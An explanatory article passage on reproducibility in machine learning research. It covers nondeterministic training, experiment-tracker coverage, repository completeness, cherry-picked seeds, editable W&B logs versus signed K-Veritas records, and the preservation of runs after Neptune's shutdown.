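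Even with the same seed, two runs can differ because computers round the result of each addition. On a machine that kept three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 if it added from left to right, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums among many threads, and the order in which the threads finish can change the last digits. These differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Rivera-Landos and colleagues consider an exact duplicate of an experiment highly unlikely and recommend aiming for the same result within a stated precision.

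In its lesson *Reproducing Machine Learning Experiments with W&B*, W&B combines run logs with GitHub for the code and conda, a package manager, for the software environment.

### How well platforms and authors cover the rest

*Do machine learning platforms provide out-of-the-box reproducibility?* (Gundersen, Shamsaliei and Isdahl, 2021) surveys 13 platforms for 22 features, such as recording the hardware, sharing data in a repository and creating a permanent identifier for an experiment. It uses the results to calculate three scores and rank the platforms.

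None of the platforms had every feature, and none let researchers state how their analysis supports a paper's claims. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, list other weak points the survey found: citations for code, data and experiments, built-in repositories, and descriptive metadata. They point out that researchers can get some of these from other services, such as GitHub for code, but that combining them takes experience many lack.

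Gundersen and colleagues also ran the same experiment on four platforms and found statistically significant differences between the results, according to *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2025). A team that moves an experiment to a new platform may therefore get different results even if its records are good.

W&B doesn't appear to have been among the 13. Albertoni and colleagues name OpenML, MLflow, Kaggle, Codalab and StudioML, plus platforms from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Isdahl and Gundersen's earlier survey, *Out-of-the-Box Reproducibility*, rated BEAT and Floydhub highest and the big technology companies' platforms poorly. Falade's *Cyber Security Requirements for Platforms Enhancing AI Reproducibility* (2023) takes a list of 14 platforms from that survey, which includes MLflow and Comet, two of W&B's closest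 competitors, but not W&B. We can't judge from these surveys how W&B would score, and all of these platforms may have changed since.

Much of what a platform leaves out has to come from the authors' code repository. In their study of GitHub links in ICML papers, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) found 1,008 working repositories for the 2024 conference. About 95% had a README file, the usual place for instructions. Only about half had a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let other people view and copy a project on the site but not use it in other ways.

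Only 39.2% of the repositories had one of the two usual files for listing the software packages a project needs. Some of the others may have listed them in the files that turn code into an installable package, which about a quarter of the repositories had. Few had automated tests. Wolter and Veeramacheneni looked at the repositories as they stood in 2025, so some authors may have added or removed files after the conference.

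Asking authors for these files may not be enough. NeurIPS guidance asks for both a licence and a package list, yet its 2024 papers provided package lists no more often than those at ICML or ICLR, another leading conference, and provided licences least often of the three. W&B can partly fill this gap by recording a package list automatically.

A repository can have all these files and still not work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers from security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran successfully, or about 18% of all the papers.

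### What a complete run history can reveal

Code and settings let a reader repeat one run. A full project also shows how many runs the authors did before picking the one in the paper.

Suppose a team changes a method in a way that makes no difference and trains it 20 times with different seeds. The scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. Each run has about an 84% chance of scoring below 81, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.84^20, or about 3%. The team therefore has about a 97% chance of getting at least one score above 81. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 81.9.

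If the team reports only the best of its 20 runs and compares it with the old method's average of 80, its paper will show a false gain of 1.9 points. With the best of five runs, the false gain would still average about 1.2 points. A reader with access to all 20 runs can average them and get a number close to 80.

Few papers protect against this by reporting repeated runs. Rivera-Landos and colleagues cite a literature survey by Pham and colleagues in which only 19.5% of papers used several identical runs for their results.

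Run histories can also expose uneven comparisons. If a project contains 200 runs that tune the new method and three that tune the older one, the new method may have performed better because it received more tuning. Other researchers can learn from crashed runs which settings to avoid.

All of this depends on the project being complete. Moving a paper's 40 runs into a clean public project, as the previous section advises, helps protect privacy, but a less careful author could use the same steps to leave out 19 of 20 seeds, and a reader who sees only the new project couldn't tell. Authors can help by stating in the report how many runs they did in total and why they left some out.

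### Why a log doesn't prove a result

Keita and Homan object that authors control their own logs. An author decides what to record and which runs to share, and can change a log before sharing it. A reviewer therefore can't use the log to confirm that the code in a paper produced the numbers in its tables.

Owners of public W&B projects can still change their runs. Through the Python interface, an owner can load a finished run, change a value in its config and save the change with `run.update()`, or delete the run with `run.delete()`. An owner can also resume a finished run and log more values to it. A dishonest author could also log false results from the start, because `wandb.log({"accuracy": 0.95})` stores an accuracy of 0.95 whether or not the script tested a model.

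Keita and Homan want conferences to require signed records from a system that authors don't control, and they have built one called K-Veritas. A researcher types `kveritas run` in front of the normal training command. While the script runs, K-Veritas copies everything the script prints, picks out the scores, and measures processor, memory and GPU use every second. It also computes a hash of each source file, a short code that changes if the file changes.

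At the end, K-Veritas reduces the record to one 64-character hash and sends it to a separate server. The server, which never receives the data or scores, signs the hash with a secret key that is never shared with the researcher. Anyone can check the signed report. If the researcher changes a single digit, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

Keita and Homan express this guarantee as a bound. The probability that a record other than the original passes the check is at most ε_sig + ε_hash, where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. The bound only covers changes made to the record after the run, so a script could still print invented scores. K-Veritas checks for this by comparing the results with the hardware activity. If a paper describes days of GPU training, for example, the record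 should show that the GPU was busy.

This comparison doesn't always work. In one of the system's public records, the evaluation took 1.8 seconds, and K-Veritas reported too few measurements to judge. The record still links the scores to the code that printed them, but it contains no evidence that the code did any real work.

K-Veritas also counts runs. It registers each run with the server when the run ends, even if it fails, and the final report gives the total. This would expose the team in the earlier example if it did all 20 runs under K-Veritas. But Keita and Homan admit that the system can't detect runs done without it. The team could try 20 seeds in private, then repeat only the best one under K-Veritas. The report would accurately show one run and a score of about 81.9.

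Keita and Homan acknowledge other gaps. A signed result can come from a badly designed experiment. Someone with deep control of the computer can feed K-Veritas false measurements, and anyone who stole the signing key could approve any record. The system also does little unless conferences require it, which they expect to take three to eight years from its first adoption. In October 2026 its public registry held 43 records. Keita and Homan don't report testing whether K-Veritas can tell honest results from fabricated ones, so it is unclear how much cheating it would catch.

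Keita and Homan recommend a requirement that their own system already meets, so they have a stake in the outcome. But they want an open standard, with competing systems and an independent non-profit in charge.

Ordinary logs are still useful because fabrication is only one cause of wrong results, and probably not the most common. Keita and Homan cite a review by Fanelli in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, while up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable practices. Respondents may not admit to fraud, so the true figures could be higher. Keita and Homan also cite Kapoor and Narayanan, who found 294 papers with data leakage, an error in which information from the test data gets into training.

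An honest author with a mistake in a paper has no reason to hide the log. A reader might notice that the learning rate in the config differs from the one in the appendix, that a baseline stopped halfway through training, or that the authors trained on a different version of the dataset. Even a partial log can reveal such errors. Logs are much less useful for catching an author who wants to deceive, so reviewers shouldn't treat a W&B link as proof that a result is real.

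### How long the records last

A W&B link works only as long as the owner keeps the account open and the project public. For academics it also depends on a free plan that W&B can end at any time.

Neptune, a rival tracker, announced on 3 December 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy it and that its hosted service would close in three months (Neptune, 2025). By the company's count, more than 60,000 AI researchers had adopted its software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Neptune stopped accepting new users at once and gave existing ones a tool for exporting their data to Parquet, a compact file format for tables, but warned that exports could take days to weeks. It promised not to pass customers' data to OpenAI.

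Neptune's service closed on 6 March 2026. According to the company's *Service shutdown overview*, it permanently deleted all the data it hosted, including runs, uploaded files and reports. Any paper that linked to a Neptune project now has a dead link. Unless the authors exported the runs in time and published them elsewhere, readers have lost the record.

Customers who ran Neptune on their own servers were better off because, according to Neptune's *FAQ*, their installations could keep running as long as their licence keys remained valid. But the company stopped offering the installation files on 8 March, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy could have trouble moving to a new server.

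OpenAI bought Neptune for its internal research platform, but CoreWeave, which bought W&B, still sells it to outside customers and so has a commercial reason to keep the service running. That reason could disappear if CoreWeave's plans change, and researchers would have no say in the decision.

### Archives and other trackers

The safest way to preserve the runs behind a paper is to put a copy in a research archive such as Zenodo or Figshare, which gives it a DOI. The student with 40 runs could write a short script to save each run's config and measurements. The script should use `scan_history`, because `history` returns only a sample of about 500 rows by default. For a run with 5,000 steps, that would leave out nine-tenths of the data points.

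The student should add the package list and the notes from the W&B report. By the earlier estimate, the measurements from these 40 runs come to about 20 MB, which Zenodo stores for free. The main drawback is the time this takes the student. Readers also lose the interactive charts and have to plot the data themselves, so it makes sense to print both the DOI and the W&B link in the paper. Model checkpoints may be too large for the archive and have to be stored elsewhere.

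With an open-source tracker such as MLflow, researchers don't depend on one company's service. They can run it on a laptop or on a server shared by a group, and nobody can cancel their copy. But someone has to maintain a shared server, control who can log in and make backups. This work often falls to a doctoral student, and the server may not stay up long after that student leaves. Runs stored on a single laptop are even easier to lose, and other people can't see them.

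Trackio, a free open-source tracker from Hugging Face, takes less work. Its basic commands have the same names as W&B's, so a simple script may need only a different import line. Trackio saves runs on the user's machine by default and can also publish them on a page that Hugging Face hosts. It has fewer features than W&B. A researcher who uses the hosted page depends on a company again, but the local copy would survive if that page closed.
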